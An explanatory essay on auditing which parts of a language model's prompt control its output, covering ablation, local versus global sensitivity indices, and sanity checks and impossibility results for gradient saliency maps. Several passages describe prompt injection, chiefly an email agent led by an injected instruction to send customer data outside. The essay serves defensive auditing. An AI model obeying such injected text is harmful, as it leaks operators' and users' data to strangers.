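# Auditing which parts of a prompt control a language model's behavior

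## The question, the parts of a prompt and the two kinds of measurement

Auditing a prompt means finding out which parts of a language model's input its output depends on. A language model is a program that takes in a text, the prompt, and produces a continuation. In a simple chat the prompt is little more than a question, but in a deployed product it usually combines text from several sources. The operator, the company that runs the product, writes a *system prompt*, the instructions that come before the conversation. The user writes a request. Many products also run the model as an agent, which can call tools such as a web browser or an email client and act on the results. Web pages, emails and program output then become part of the prompt too. Strangers wrote much of this material, and some of it contains instructions. Those that neither the operator nor the user wrote are called *injected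 content*.

Suppose an email assistant forwards a customer list to an unknown address. An auditor can see from the log that an incoming email asked for the list, that the system prompt had a loosely worded rule about sharing files with partners, and that the user had told the assistant to deal with everything in the inbox. The auditor can't tell from the log which of these the forwarding depended on, or whether it took two of them together, but can find out by changing the prompt and running the model again. *Local methods* measure the influence of the parts at or near one prompt, while *global methods* measure it over a stated range of prompts, varying all the parts. The two kinds of method can rank the same parts differently and both be correct.

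### From separate messages to one sequence

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a public description of how the company wants its models to behave, describes a prompt as a conversation, a list of messages that an application gives the model. Each message has a role that identifies its source: "system" for OpenAI, "developer" for the business that builds on OpenAI's models, "user" for the end user, "assistant" for the model's own earlier replies, and "tool" for the output of a program. Elsewhere, "system prompt" usually means whatever the operator placed before the conversation, which includes developer messages.

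Software then converts the messages into tokens, each about the size of a word or part of a word. When the model calls a tool, the application appends the tool's response as a new message and runs the model again. This repeats until the model ends its turn. A web page the agent opened early in a task therefore stays in the input for later steps, along with everything the model has since written about it.

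At each step, the model receives a single sequence. OpenAI's documentation for harmony, the message format of its open-weight gpt-oss models, gives an example in which the system message consists of a start marker, the word "system", a message marker, the text and an end marker. The developer's message follows immediately in the same arrangement. Only such markers separate the operator's words from anyone else's in the string. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) likewise describes the model's input as a single continuous stream that holds system instructions, user queries, dialogue history, retrieved content and the model's own reasoning.

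Role markers do not settle how much each stretch of text can influence the output, or even how the model represents the text's source. Ye and colleagues found that a passage's style outweighed its marker in that representation. They trained classifiers on a model's internal states to recognize which role marker enclosed a passage, using the same web text under every marker so that the classifiers could not rely on wording. They then applied the classifiers to a short conversation about gardening. The classifiers identified the passages of model reasoning as reasoning with an average probability of 85% with the correct markers, 83% without any markers, and 85% with the whole conversation inside user markers.

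Labels still have effects of their own. In *The Self-Correction Illusion*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) placed a wrong claim in a model's own reasoning, repeated it as a user message, a tool response or an entry in a system memory block, and asked the model to check the work. The models explicitly rejected the claim 23 to 93 percentage points more often than in a baseline without the second copy, a significant rise in 10 of 12 combinations of model and task. The label can't explain the whole rise, because the baseline lacked the copy as well as the label, and Chen and colleagues attribute part of it to the bare boundary around the copy. Comparing one label with another isolates the label's effect better. On 30 arithmetic problems, Qwen2.5-72B rejected the byte-identical claim in 43% of cases when it arrived as a tool response and in 70% when it arrived in a memory block. An auditor should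 therefore vary the label separately from the words under it.

A *prompt part* is any stretch of the input that an audit treats as one unit, such as a token, a sentence, a paragraph or a whole message. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) used the paragraphs of a 12-paragraph system prompt, each with its own instruction. Claude, Anthropic's language model, designed eight user queries, each aimed at one paragraph. A multiplication problem, for example, was aimed at the paragraph that required step-by-step solutions. The experimenters then checked whether that paragraph's share of the *attribution*, a score for how much each part of the input contributed to an output, rose compared with a neutral query. *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026) divides each prompt more coarsely, into three components by meaning. The choice of unit limits what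 an audit can find. If the whole system prompt is one part, the audit can't show which of its rules was responsible. If every word is a part, a rule can look unimportant because its sentence still makes sense when any single word is removed.

An auditor also needs the complete input, because they cannot vary hidden parts, but not everyone has it. According to the *Model Spec*, developers may not know that OpenAI has inserted system messages or what those messages contain, and ChatGPT users may not know that the product has cut a conversation that grew too long for the model.

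### Why the final answer is not enough

Operators need to know which part of a prompt caused an output because the fix depends on it. Rewriting a system prompt rule can fix a bad reply that the rule caused, but it may do nothing if a retrieved document was the cause. Security teams want to know, before an attacker does, whether outside text can steer an agent. Outside auditors and investigators have to determine whose words led to a harmful action, because the operator, the user and a third party bear different responsibility for it.

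*From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of methods for recording what agents do, argues that even a correct final answer does not show which evidence supported it, whether the tool calls were justified or where a failure began. The survey also distinguishes evidence that *supports* a conclusion from a step in the execution that *influences* it. A false item in an agent's memory can cause an action without supporting any conclusion. Someone who searches a transcript for the passage that best justifies an output may therefore choose one that had no effect on it.

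Asking a model which parts of a prompt influenced its answer cannot replace testing their effect. In one experiment in *Did the Model Use That?* (2026), a model almost always followed a system-prompt note that stated an answer. Even after training meant to make its reports of such influence accurate, the model credited the note in only 2% of the cases where the note had changed its answer.

### Control as a difference under intervention

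The definition of control that suits an audit is about intervention. A part controls an output if the output would differ were the part different. To test this, the auditor performs an *ablation*: remove or replace the part, run the model again and compare. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) gives the idea a compact form. Let *x* be the input, *x̃* the tokens to remove and *M* the model. The effect of the removal is

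*d*( *M*(*x*), *M*(*x* without *x̃*) ),

where *d* is some measure of the difference between two outputs. In the version that Bau Lab's *Week 7*, a set of course notes on attribution, teaches, the analyst records the probability *p* of the original output, removes token *i*, records the new probability *pᵢ*, and takes the drop *p* − *pᵢ* as the token's score. Going through the parts one at a time while the rest of the prompt stays as it was is *leave-one-out*.

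The measured effect of an instruction depends on the choice of *d*. Deleting an instruction to be polite, for example, may change every sentence of a reply but not the agent's action. The deletion then has a large effect if *d* counts changed words, but none if *d* records whether the agent sent the file. An auditor has to specify the output of interest before measuring anything, and has to allow for the same prompt producing different answers on different runs.

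Even when the output is fixed, "which part controls it?" can mean different things. An incident investigator has one prompt and its output, and wants to know which changes to the prompt would have led to a different output. Leave-one-out and gradient attribution are local methods suited to this question. Gradient attribution uses the derivative of an output score with respect to the numbers that encode the input, so it measures the effect of a very small change to that prompt.

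A team about to release an agent wants to know which parts of a prompt matter across all the prompts the agent will receive, which can't be learned from a single prompt. The team has to specify the possible alternatives for each part and their probabilities, together called the *input distribution*, and then measure how the output varies as all the parts vary. The distinction between local and global measurement comes from sensitivity analysis, the study of how uncertain inputs affect the results of a computer simulation. *A Review of Bayesian Surrogate Modeling for High-Dimensional Computer Simulations* (2026) uses it to classify that field's methods.

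Miao and Matveev (2025), in *Application of Sensitivity Analysis Methods for Studying Neural Network Models*, used both kinds on neural networks. For a small network that predicted diabetes from eight clinical measurements, they varied all eight together over up to 65,536 sample points and found that glucose, body mass index and age had the largest effects on their own. For an image classifier, they changed one pixel at a time and recorded the response, because an image has too many pixels for the global calculation. Similarly, the global calculation suits a prompt divided into a handful of parts better than one divided into individual words.

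Researchers already use global measurement on language models. *Brittlebench* (2026) divides the variance in benchmark results among the difficulty of the test items, changes in the prompt, and variation between runs. The experiment ran each item once with each version of the prompt, so it could not separate the last two, and its figure for the prompt is an upper bound.

Measurements can't determine which parts of a prompt *ought* to matter, so companies set rules for this. OpenAI's *our approach to the model spec* explains that rules are needed because instructions from OpenAI, developers and users can conflict. The 2025 version of the *Model Spec* ranks its own unalterable rules first, followed by system messages, developer messages, user messages and defaults. Tool output, the model's own earlier messages and quoted text are at the bottom, under the heading "No Authority". The model should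 ignore instructions in this material unless a higher source has delegated authority to them. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced a replacement on October 29, 2026, and Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that the new text includes an updated chain of command.

Such a ranking describes intended behavior, and in the 2025 text OpenAI acknowledged that its production models did not yet fully reflect it. An audit can find the discrepancies, but the auditor has to interpret the scores carefully, because a high attribution score for tool output can reflect correct behavior. If a user asks about tomorrow's weather, the answer should depend heavily on the forecast that the tool returned, but the model should not obey a command inside that forecast. To distinguish the influence of the data from that of the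 command, an auditor has to vary them separately.

### What goes in the place of a removed part

The question "Would the output differ if the part differed?" is incomplete until someone specifies how the part would differ. For example, an auditor can do at least four things with a system rule that forbids sending customer data outside the company, and they test different claims.

Deleting the rule shows whether the behavior depends on its presence, but it also shortens the prompt, shifts everything after it and may leave other sentences referring to missing text. Bau Lab warns that inputs with missing pieces can be unnatural, and that a model's behavior on them may not reflect its normal operation. Replacing the rule with neutral text of similar length avoids some of these problems and tests whether the rule's content matters beyond there being text in that position. If paraphrasing the rule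 changes the output, the output depended on the wording. Swapping in another rule of the same kind, such as one about refunds or a different company's data policy, shows whether it matters which rule the operator chose. ReAGent, a method Bau Lab also describes, applies the same idea to single tokens, replacing each with plausible alternatives.

In practice, neutral text is hard to write. *Identify, Classify, Act* (2026) tests whether an instruction embedded in outside data is necessary to an output by making four substitutions. One deletes the instruction, and another weakens it to an optional suggestion. The other two replace it with text that describes itself either as only background or as related context that does not define the required workflow. Neither of these replacements is neutral, because each tells the model how to treat it. If the output changes, the cause may be the loss of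 the original instruction or the addition of the disclaimer, and comparing the result with plain deletion is a way to find out which.

An experiment with a database agent shows how much the choice can change a conclusion. In *What Does Tool Ablation Measure?*, Khoeurn, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied an agent that answers questions by writing queries in SQL, the standard language for databases. One of its tools, a translator, turned a structured request into SQL. The agent could see the real names of the tables and columns only in the translator's output. Removing the tool therefore removed both its function and the information its replies had brought into the prompt.

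Khoeurn and colleagues ran the agent with the translator, without it, and with a substitute that looked up the real names and did nothing else. On 197 tasks with Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, averaged over three runs, the success rates were 64.8% with the translator, 58.2% with nothing in its place and 83.1% with the lookup. The usual comparison, translator against nothing, gives the translator a contribution of 6.6 percentage points, too small to be statistically significant. The lookup splits that number in two:

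64.8 − 58.2 = (64.8 − 83.1) + (83.1 − 58.2)

or 6.6 = −18.3 + 24.9. Seeing the names was worth almost 25 points, and having the translator rather than the lookup cost the agent about 18. Deletion had reported only the small sum of two large effects.

The split depends on the lookup supplying the same information as the translator, so Khoeurn and colleagues counted the relevant column names the agent had seen before its final query. The average was 13.6 with the translator and 13.7 with the lookup. The two still differed in their instructions and the form of their replies, so the −18.3 measures the effect of the translator's whole interface, not just translation. Some of that effect also reflects defects in this particular translator. Of the roughly 42 tasks per run that the agent failed with the translator and solved with the lookup, 11 involved a request for a quantity that the translator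 could not compile.

In a further test on 135 tasks from another set of databases, the experimenters replaced every table and column name with a meaningless code, so that the agent could no longer guess names from the business vocabulary. Success without the translator fell from 76.8% to 22.2%. In the deletion test, the translator's benefit rose from 3.2 points with the original names to 56.8 points with the codes. The translator remained 8.4 points worse than the lookup in both conditions. Its measured benefit rose because the agent could no longer get the information elsewhere, since the tool itself was unchanged.

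Suppose an agent's prompt contains a suspicious email with an injected instruction. Deleting the whole email also removes the names, dates and requests the agent needs for its legitimate task, so any change in its behavior may have nothing to do with the instruction. Removing only the instruction, or swapping the email for a similar one without it, gives a result that is easier to interpret.

### A worked example with three parts

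Local and global measurements can give different results even when the auditor has dealt with all of this, as a small invented case shows. An agent's prompt has three parts: a system rule against sending data (*S*), a user request (*U*), and an injected instruction to send data to an outside address (*I*). The agent behaves deterministically. It sends data only if *I* is present and *S* is absent, and *U* makes no difference.

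For the global measurement, each part is present with probability 1/2, independently of the others, and absent parts are simply deleted. This gives eight equally likely prompts. Since *U* has no effect, four rows can describe them, each with probability 1/4.

| Rule *S* | Injected instruction *I* | Data sent? | If only *S* is switched | If only *I* is switched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| present | present | no | output changes | no change |
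| present | absent | no | no change | no change |
| absent | present | yes | output changes | output changes |
| absent | absent | no | no change | output changes |

*Y* is 1 if the agent sends data and 0 if it does not. The average of *Y* is 1/4. For a quantity that is either 0 or 1, the variance is the average times one minus the average, so the output variance is 1/4 × 3/4 = 3/16. A global method divides this variance among the parts of the prompt.

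The *first-order index* of a part is the share of the variance that the part explains on its own. *From Heat Stress to Perception* (2026), which applies the method to a model of how people feel heat, gives the formula:

first-order index of *X* = Var( E[*Y* | *X*] ) / Var(*Y*).

Here E[*Y* | *X*] is the average output once *X* is known. When the rule is present, the agent never sends data, so the average is 0. When the rule is absent, the agent sends data whenever the injection is there, so the average is 1/2. The average takes each value half the time, so its variance is 1/16. Dividing this by the variance of *Y*, 3/16, gives an index of 1/3. For *I*, the average is 0 without the injection and 1/2 with it, so the index is also 1/3. For *U*, the average is 1/4 either way, so it has no variance and the index is 0.

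*Parametric Sensitivity Analysis* (2025) explains the first-order index more intuitively, as the expected fall in variance from fixing one input. If the rule is fixed as present, the output has no variance, and if it is fixed as absent, the output is equally likely to be 0 or 1, with variance 1/4. The average variance is 1/8, or 2/16, which is one third less than the original 3/16.

*S* and *I* each account for a third of the variance on their own. The remaining third comes from their *interaction*, the part of their joint effect that is not the sum of their separate effects, which arises because the injection works only when the rule is missing. *Structured Neural Chaos* (2026) defines the *total index* of a part as its own share plus the share of every interaction that involves it, so *S* and *I* each have a total index of 1/3 + 1/3 = 2/3, and *U* still has 0. The totals add up to more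 than 1 because the interaction counts toward both *S* and *I*.

Suppose the deployed prompt contains all three parts, as in the first row of the table. The agent sends nothing. Deleting *I* or *U* alone doesn't change this, but deleting *S* makes the agent send the data. Leave-one-out therefore assigns the whole effect to the system rule and ranks the injected instruction equally with the harmless user request, while the global indices rank the injected instruction equally with the rule.

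Both results are correct. In the deployed prompt, the rule already blocks the injection, so removing the injection cannot change what the agent does. But half of the prompts in the whole range have no rule, and in those the injection alone determines whether data leaves. The local result is the right one for an investigator who wants to know why nothing leaked on this occasion. It would mislead a security team that wants to know whether strangers' text can steer the agent, because the zero for *I* holds only while the rule stays in place and works.

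The last two columns of the table show how the two measurements are related. Switching *S* alone changes the output in two of the four rows, and switching *I* alone also changes it in two, though not the same two. Where switching a part changes the output, the output is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so its variance is 1/4. In the other rows the variance is 0. The average is therefore 1/8, and dividing it by the output's overall variance, 3/16, gives a total index of 2/3. The total index in this example is thus the local test repeated at every prompt, averaged and rescaled, while leave-one-out at the deployed prompt uses only one row of that average.

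A local audit can recover some of what it missed by deleting parts in pairs. The agent sends data when *S* is deleted but not when both *S* and *I* are deleted, which exposes the injection. Single deletions are prone to this kind of miss. Bau Lab lists tokens that matter together but not individually among the cases where attribution fails. Deletion also misses a cause in the third row, where the rule is absent and the agent has already sent the data. Leave-one-out correctly shows that the injection was necessary, but it cannot show that the missing rule was also to blame, because there is nothing to delete. The auditor would have to think of the rule and add it.

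The indices depend on how often each part appears in the prompts. Suppose that injected instructions appear in one prompt in a hundred instead of one in two, and nothing else changes. The first-order index of the rule falls from 1/3 to about 0.005, and the total index of the injection rises from 2/3 to about 0.995. The agent has not changed, but most prompts now contain no injection for the rule to act on, and nearly all the variation in output involves whether an injection is present. If the rule is present in every prompt, as it would be in the logs of a well-run product, the agent never sends data, so the variance is zero and the indices, which divide by it, are undefined. The operator therefore has to run the agent without the rule to measure what it contributes.

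## The 2018 tests that some gradient heat maps failed

Researchers developed gradient attribution before today's chatbots existed, for image classifiers, which are neural networks that score how well each possible label, such as "dog" or "fireboat", fits a picture. They displayed the results as heat maps called saliency maps, with the highest-scoring pixels brightest. The maps often looked convincing because they lit up the object in the picture. In 2018 researchers at Google Brain found that some maps looked just as convincing when the network had random weights and so had learned nothing. Their tests became the standard check on a heat map, though researchers still disagree about how much a pass or a failure proves.

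### From slope to score

Write *x* for the picture as a list of pixel values, and *S*(*x*) for the score of the label under study. The *plain gradient* gives pixel *i* the attribution

∂*S*/∂*xᵢ*,

the rate at which the score changes when that pixel changes very slightly and the others stay the same. *Gradient times input* multiplies this by the pixel's value:

*xᵢ* × ∂*S*/∂*xᵢ*.

*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) traces the product to linear models, where analysts routinely multiply each coefficient by its feature's value. If *S* = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂, the product *w*₁*x*₁ is exactly what the first pixel adds to the score. In a neural network the slope differs from point to point, so the product no longer has that meaning.

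A function with one input shows what can go wrong. Let *y* = sigmoid(10(*x* − 0.5)), where sigmoid(*z*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*z*)). This S-shaped curve climbs from 0.007 at *x* = 0 to 0.993 at *x* = 1, mostly near the middle. Its slope, 10*y*(1 − *y*), is 2.5 at *x* = 0.5 but only 10 × 0.993 × 0.007, or about 0.07, at *x* = 1. Gradient times input is also about 0.07 there, because *x* is 1. Anyone who read 0.07 as the importance of *x* would conclude that it hardly mattered, even though *y* depends on nothing else and changes by about 0.99 as *x* moves from 0 to 1.

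This failure is called *saturation*. The output has already responded to the input and levelled off, so a small further change in the input has little or no effect. Saturation is a particular risk when the model is confident and the output is a probability close to 0 or 1. Sundararajan and colleagues give an example in which the slope becomes exactly 0, *f*(*x*) = 1 − ReLU(1 − *x*). ReLU, a common building block of neural networks, leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0. The function rises from 0 to 1 as *x* goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat, so its gradient at *x* = 2 is 0.

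Their remedy, *integrated gradients*, averages the slope along a straight line from a reference input, the *baseline* *x*′, to the actual input, and multiplies the average by the distance travelled:

IG*ᵢ*(*x*) = (*xᵢ* − *x*′*ᵢ*) × ∫₀¹ ∂*S*(*x*′ + α(*x* − *x*′))/∂*xᵢ* dα.

As α goes from 0 to 1, the point at which the formula takes the slope moves from the baseline to the input. For the sigmoid, with a baseline of 0, the result is 0.987, the whole change in *y*. A computer approximates the integral with a sum. With just four points, at 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, the slopes are 0.70, 2.50, 0.70 and 0.07, and their average of 0.99 is close to the exact result. For real networks, Sundararajan and colleagues usually needed between 20 and 300 points to come within 5% of the integral, and as many as 1,000 for a translation system.

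An analyst can check the sum because integrated gradients have a property called *completeness*. The attributions of all the inputs add up to *S*(*x*) − *S*(*x*′), the difference between the scores at the input and the baseline.

### The baseline

Integrated gradients measure a change from the baseline, so the result depends on which baseline is used. In the sigmoid example, changing the baseline from 0 to 0.5 cuts the attribution from 0.99 to 0.49, and a baseline of 1 makes it 0. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend an input that represents no signal and has a score near zero. They use a black image for pictures, and for text they replace each word's embedding, the list of numbers that encodes it, with zeros. No actual text has that encoding, but they report that it works well, and suggest that this is because training tends to give unimportant words embeddings close to zero.

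Even with the same baseline, attribution methods can divide the credit for a joint effect differently. Suppose the output is the smaller of two inputs, the baseline is (0, 0) and the actual input is (1, 3). Integrated gradients assign the whole change of 1 to the first input, because it is the smaller one all along the straight line from the baseline to the actual input. The Shapley method, from the economics of cost sharing, switches the inputs from baseline to actual value one at a time and averages each input's effect over the possible orders, which gives each input 1/2. Sundararajan and colleagues considered the choice between these answers somewhat subjective. Both methods include the interaction in the individual scores, so a reader of the heat map can't see it.

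Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, showed how easily a baseline can go wrong. They took a network that recognized handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard collection of white digits on black, with pixel values from 0 to 1. Then they subtracted 1 from every pixel, so that values ran from −1 to 0, and adjusted the network to compensate. A unit in its first layer computes *w*·*x* + *b*. If *m* is the shift, replacing *b* with *b* − *w*·*m* gives

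*w*·(*x* + *m*) + *b* − *w*·*m* = *w*·*x* + *b*,

so every later calculation, and every output, is the same as before.

Plain gradient maps were identical for the two networks, but gradient times input produced different ones because it gives any pixel with the value 0 an attribution of 0. Those pixels are the black background in the original encoding and the white strokes of the digit after the shift. Integrated gradients with an all-zero baseline also failed, since zero means black in one encoding and white in the other. When Kindermans and colleagues used the darkest value in the data as the baseline, the maps matched.

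Kindermans and colleagues then made that baseline fail too by shifting the pixels in a checkerboard pattern, which appeared in the heat map. In another experiment, they chose a drawing of a cat as the map they wanted and calculated a shift that would make gradient-times-input produce it for a chosen image. An analyst who knows about the shift can protect integrated gradients by moving the baseline along with the data, which keeps the path and distance between them the same. This requires knowing what "absent" looks like in the encoding, which they pointed out is harder to check in language and audio than in pictures.

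### Randomizing the weights and the labels

Even with a good baseline, a map may not reflect anything the network has learned. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues tested this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) by removing what the network had learned and checking whether the maps changed.

They mainly used Inception v3, a network trained to classify ImageNet photographs, along with smaller networks trained on MNIST and on Fashion MNIST, a similar set of clothing pictures. In the *model parameter randomization test*, they replaced the learned weights of the top layer, the one nearest the output, with random numbers and computed the map again. They then randomized the next layer down as well, and continued until no learned weights remained, which took 17 steps in Inception v3. In a variant of the test, they randomized one layer at a time and kept the rest intact.

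Adebayo and colleagues looked at the maps and also measured their similarity to the originals in four ways. Two used Spearman rank correlation, which compares how two maps rank their pixels by attribution, once with the plus and minus signs and once without. The third, the structural similarity index, compares small patches of the maps, and the fourth compares the directions of their edges. To calibrate the measures, they compared gradient maps with random noise, and all four averaged within 0.002 of zero.

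| Method | How it makes the map | Effect of randomizing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | slope of the score at each pixel | map changes |
| GradCAM | gradients at the last convolutional layer, combined into a coarse map | map changes |
| Gradient times input | slope times pixel value | signs change, outline of the object stays |
| Integrated gradients | average slope from the baseline, times distance from it | signs change, outline of the object stays |
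| Guided backpropagation | gradient, with negative values set to zero at each ReLU on the way back | almost no change |
| Guided GradCAM | GradCAM times guided backpropagation | almost no change |

The results in the middle rows depend on how the maps are compared. With several blocks of Inception v3 randomized, the shape of a bird was still recognizable in the integrated-gradients map, and the rank correlation ignoring signs stayed high. When signs were included, the correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized, a change that a person comparing the pictures by eye would have missed.

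Adebayo and colleagues also computed guided backpropagation maps for an X-ray of a child's hand, using a network trained to estimate age from bones and a copy with completely random weights. The two maps were almost indistinguishable.

In the *data randomization test*, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the training pictures and trained the network until it had memorized more than 95% of them. It could only guess the labels of new pictures. Plain gradient maps differed substantially from those of a network trained on the correct labels, and so did SmoothGrad maps, which average the gradient over noisy copies of the picture. Guided backpropagation maps changed somewhat but still marked most of the digit as evidence for the label. The digit was also still clearly visible in the maps from gradient times input and integrated gradients, and Adebayo and colleagues thought an analyst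 might well accept those maps as legitimate. According to a later review, *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023), only two of the tested methods fully passed.

The trained network can recognize the bird and the random one can't, and the difference is entirely due to their weights. If a map stays the same when random weights replace the trained ones, it carries no information about the weights, and nobody can use it to find out what the network learned or why it went wrong. The same holds for labels. If an explanation of a CT scan stays the same after someone assigns the diagnoses at random, it doesn't explain the link between scan and diagnosis. Such a map may still reflect the network's architecture, which both versions share. A map that does change with the weights can still be wrong about which pixels matter.

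### Why the outline survives

A classical edge detector marks sharp changes in an image's brightness, using no network and no training data. Adebayo and colleagues compared its output with the saliency maps and found them strikingly similar, especially the maps from guided backpropagation and its variants. Edges also tend to coincide with the object that a person expects the classifier to use. A viewer who sees a dog's outline highlighted is therefore inclined to believe that the network relied on the dog, although an edge detector would have produced much the same picture.

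For gradient times input, the outline comes from multiplying by the picture. Adebayo and colleagues multiplied one picture by two different sets of random numbers in place of the gradient. The products looked alike because the picture's own structure dominated. The effect is extreme on MNIST, where black pixels have the value 0, so their product is 0 whatever the gradient is. The same happens with integrated gradients. For a linear model with weights *w*, they reduce to (*x* − *x*′) × *w* at each pixel. (Their paper prints half this value, which would violate completeness.) With random weights and a black baseline, this product is a noisy copy of the picture, while the plain gradient is *w*, which is pure noise.

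The network's architecture can also make edges appear in a heat map. Adebayo and colleagues analyzed a one-layer network that slides a 3 × 3 filter over the picture, applies ReLU at each position and adds up the results. The gradient at a pixel depends only on which of the nine ReLUs around it are active. This pattern of active ReLUs is the same throughout a uniform region, so the gradient is constant there. The pattern changes at an edge, which makes the edge visible in the map whether or not the filter has learned anything.

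Gupta and Arora (2019) proposed a fix in *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks*. They computed a gradient-times-input map for every label and found that many pixels scored high in several maps, including pixels irrelevant to the classification. Their method keeps a pixel with a positive score only if the chosen label's score is the highest, and one with a negative score only if it is the lowest. In a randomized network, each of the *k* labels is equally likely to have the highest or lowest score, so the method removes a pixel with probability 1 − 1/*k*. With ten labels, it removes about nine-tenths of the map and passes the tests. Because it passes largely by removing pixels, the result is weak evidence that the pixels left in a trained network's map are the right ones.

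### The dispute over the tests

The first objection came before the full 2018 paper was out, in reply to a workshop version, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values*. In *A Note about* (2018), Sundararajan and Taly, two of the inventors of integrated gradients, looked at attributions with their signs, and on that basis integrated gradients pass the weight test. The full paper reported the correlation with and without signs, and the signs did change. So "failed" overstates the finding about integrated gradients, which is that the usual display hides a change in the attributions by dropping their signs.

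Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argued that the outcome depends on the task as well as the method. An MNIST picture contains only one digit. The map for a network that recognizes digits should highlight that digit, but the map for a random network may highlight it too, because there is nothing else in the picture. The similarity between the maps is then not evidence against the method. ImageNet photographs, with one centered object each, may have the same effect.

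In causal terms, the task is a *confounder*. It influences what the trained network learns and also which pictures the experimenter compares the maps on. Yona and Greenfeld proposed to average over tasks:

effect at *x* = Σ*ₜ* Pr(*t* | *x*) × [ *E*(*x*; *Mₜ*) − *E*(*x*; *M*′) ].

Here *E*(*x*; *M*) is the map for picture *x* and network *M*, *Mₜ* is a network trained on task *t*, *M*′ is a random network, and Pr(*t* | *x*) is the probability of task *t* given picture *x*. Adebayo and colleagues had in effect used only the natural task for each collection of pictures.

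Yona and Greenfeld then designed tasks for which a trained network should rely on different parts of the image than a random one would. In one, they deleted the bottom half of some digits and trained a network to tell whether a digit was complete. On a complete digit, the guided backpropagation map now differed clearly from that of a random network. In another, they added a rectangle or a circle to some of the digits, and trained one network to name the shape and another to name the digit. Both networks reached 99% accuracy, and guided backpropagation and the plain gradient each highlighted the object that the network was trained to name. For a third task, they pasted pairs of ImageNet pictures side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only one of the two determined the label. After training, the maps were positive only on the picture that determined the label, while the maps for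 random networks were positive on both.

These experiments refute the general claim that guided backpropagation ignores the model. But the X-ray map still fails, because the trained and random networks gave the same picture on that task, and a radiologist could learn nothing from it about what the training had achieved. A pass or failure is best read as a result for one method on a particular model and task, so anyone who relies on a heat map should run the test on their own model and task. Yona and Greenfeld concluded, more pessimistically, that if both methods pass once the tasks are suitable, the test may be too weak to choose between them.

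Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021) found the same dependence. They reported in *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* that the conclusions from images do not transfer directly to text.

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, criticized using the randomization test to rank methods. They compared it with a test of *faithfulness*, the agreement between attribution scores and what happens when the input changes. In each of 1,000 ImageNet pictures, they blurred the 30 highest-scoring regions one after another and recorded how far the network's output fell. Guided backpropagation, which had done badly on the randomization test, did substantially better on this one than the plain gradient, gradient times input and integrated gradients.

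One reason for the mismatch is that noise scores well in the randomization test. The structural similarity index contains a term for the covariance between two maps, and unrelated noise has a covariance of zero, so a method that returned random pixels would get one of the best possible scores. Plain gradients in deep ReLU networks are noisy, which may explain part of their success.

The other reason is that randomizing the top of a network leaves much of its computation intact. If the untouched lower layers do not respond to a patch of lake, no random layer on top can make the output depend on it, and a faithful map should leave the lake blank before and after randomization. Strong activations also tend to stay influential. Binder and colleagues proved a bound on how often a group of weak activations will outweigh a group of strong ones under random weights, which is at most about 3% when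 the groups are the same size and the strong activations are ten times as strong. In networks with skip connections, which carry signals around a layer unchanged, the outputs before and after randomizing that layer were clearly correlated, so a map that changed completely would misrepresent the network.

Binder and colleagues accept that randomizing the weights should change the map, but they object to drawing conclusions from how much it changes. They would use the similarity score only to decide whether there was any effect. *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2024) instead tries to repair the measurement, and offers two variants. One averages out noise by sampling, and the other replaces similarity with a check of whether the map becomes more complex when the whole network is randomized.

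Faithfulness tests are not a reliable standard either. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics* (Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues, 2019) examined several of these tests on one image classifier. A typical test changes pixels one at a time, as in leave-one-out, and correlates the resulting drops in output with the attributions. The results depended on details such as whether the experimenters replaced a pixel with the average color or a random one. The tests could be unreliable for individual maps, and different tests did not seem to measure the same thing. Binder and colleagues likewise concede that blurred pictures are partly implausible inputs and that altering the pictures another way would give different numbers.

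### What the impossibility theorems rule out

Experiments like these can't show whether a better-designed method would settle the matter. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proved that a large family of methods can't settle questions about what happens near a given input, however well the methods are designed.

The family consists of methods that are both complete and linear. A *complete* method's attributions add up to the model's output minus its average output over the baseline. When the output is a sum of functions of one feature each, a *linear* method, in their sense, gives each feature the attribution it would get from its own function alone. The family includes integrated gradients and SHAP, a popular method based on Shapley values. It excludes the plain gradient, which isn't complete.

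A one-dimensional example shows the core of the argument. Suppose the baseline is 0 and the input is *x* = 1. Model A is *f*(*x*) = *x*. Model B rises as 1.5*x* until it reaches 1.2 at *x* = 0.8, then falls as 2 − *x*. Both models are 0 at the baseline and 1 at the input, so completeness forces both attributions to be 1. But a small increase in *x* from 1 raises the output of A and lowers that of B, and someone who has only the attribution can't tell which model it came from. Linearity extends the argument to models with many features, because the same example can be built on one feature without involving the others.

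The theorem puts this as a statistical test. A user wants to decide between two descriptions of the model near *x*, such as "rising" and "falling", from the attribution alone. *Specificity* is the probability of correctly keeping the first description, *sensitivity* that of correctly switching to the second, each for the least favorable model that fits. For any complete and linear method,

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity.

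A coin toss achieves equality. The proof assumes that the baseline puts some weight outside the neighborhood the user asks about, as a black image normally does. It also assumes that the class of possible models includes ones that behave as described near *x* and continue piecewise linearly elsewhere, as ReLU networks of moderate size can.

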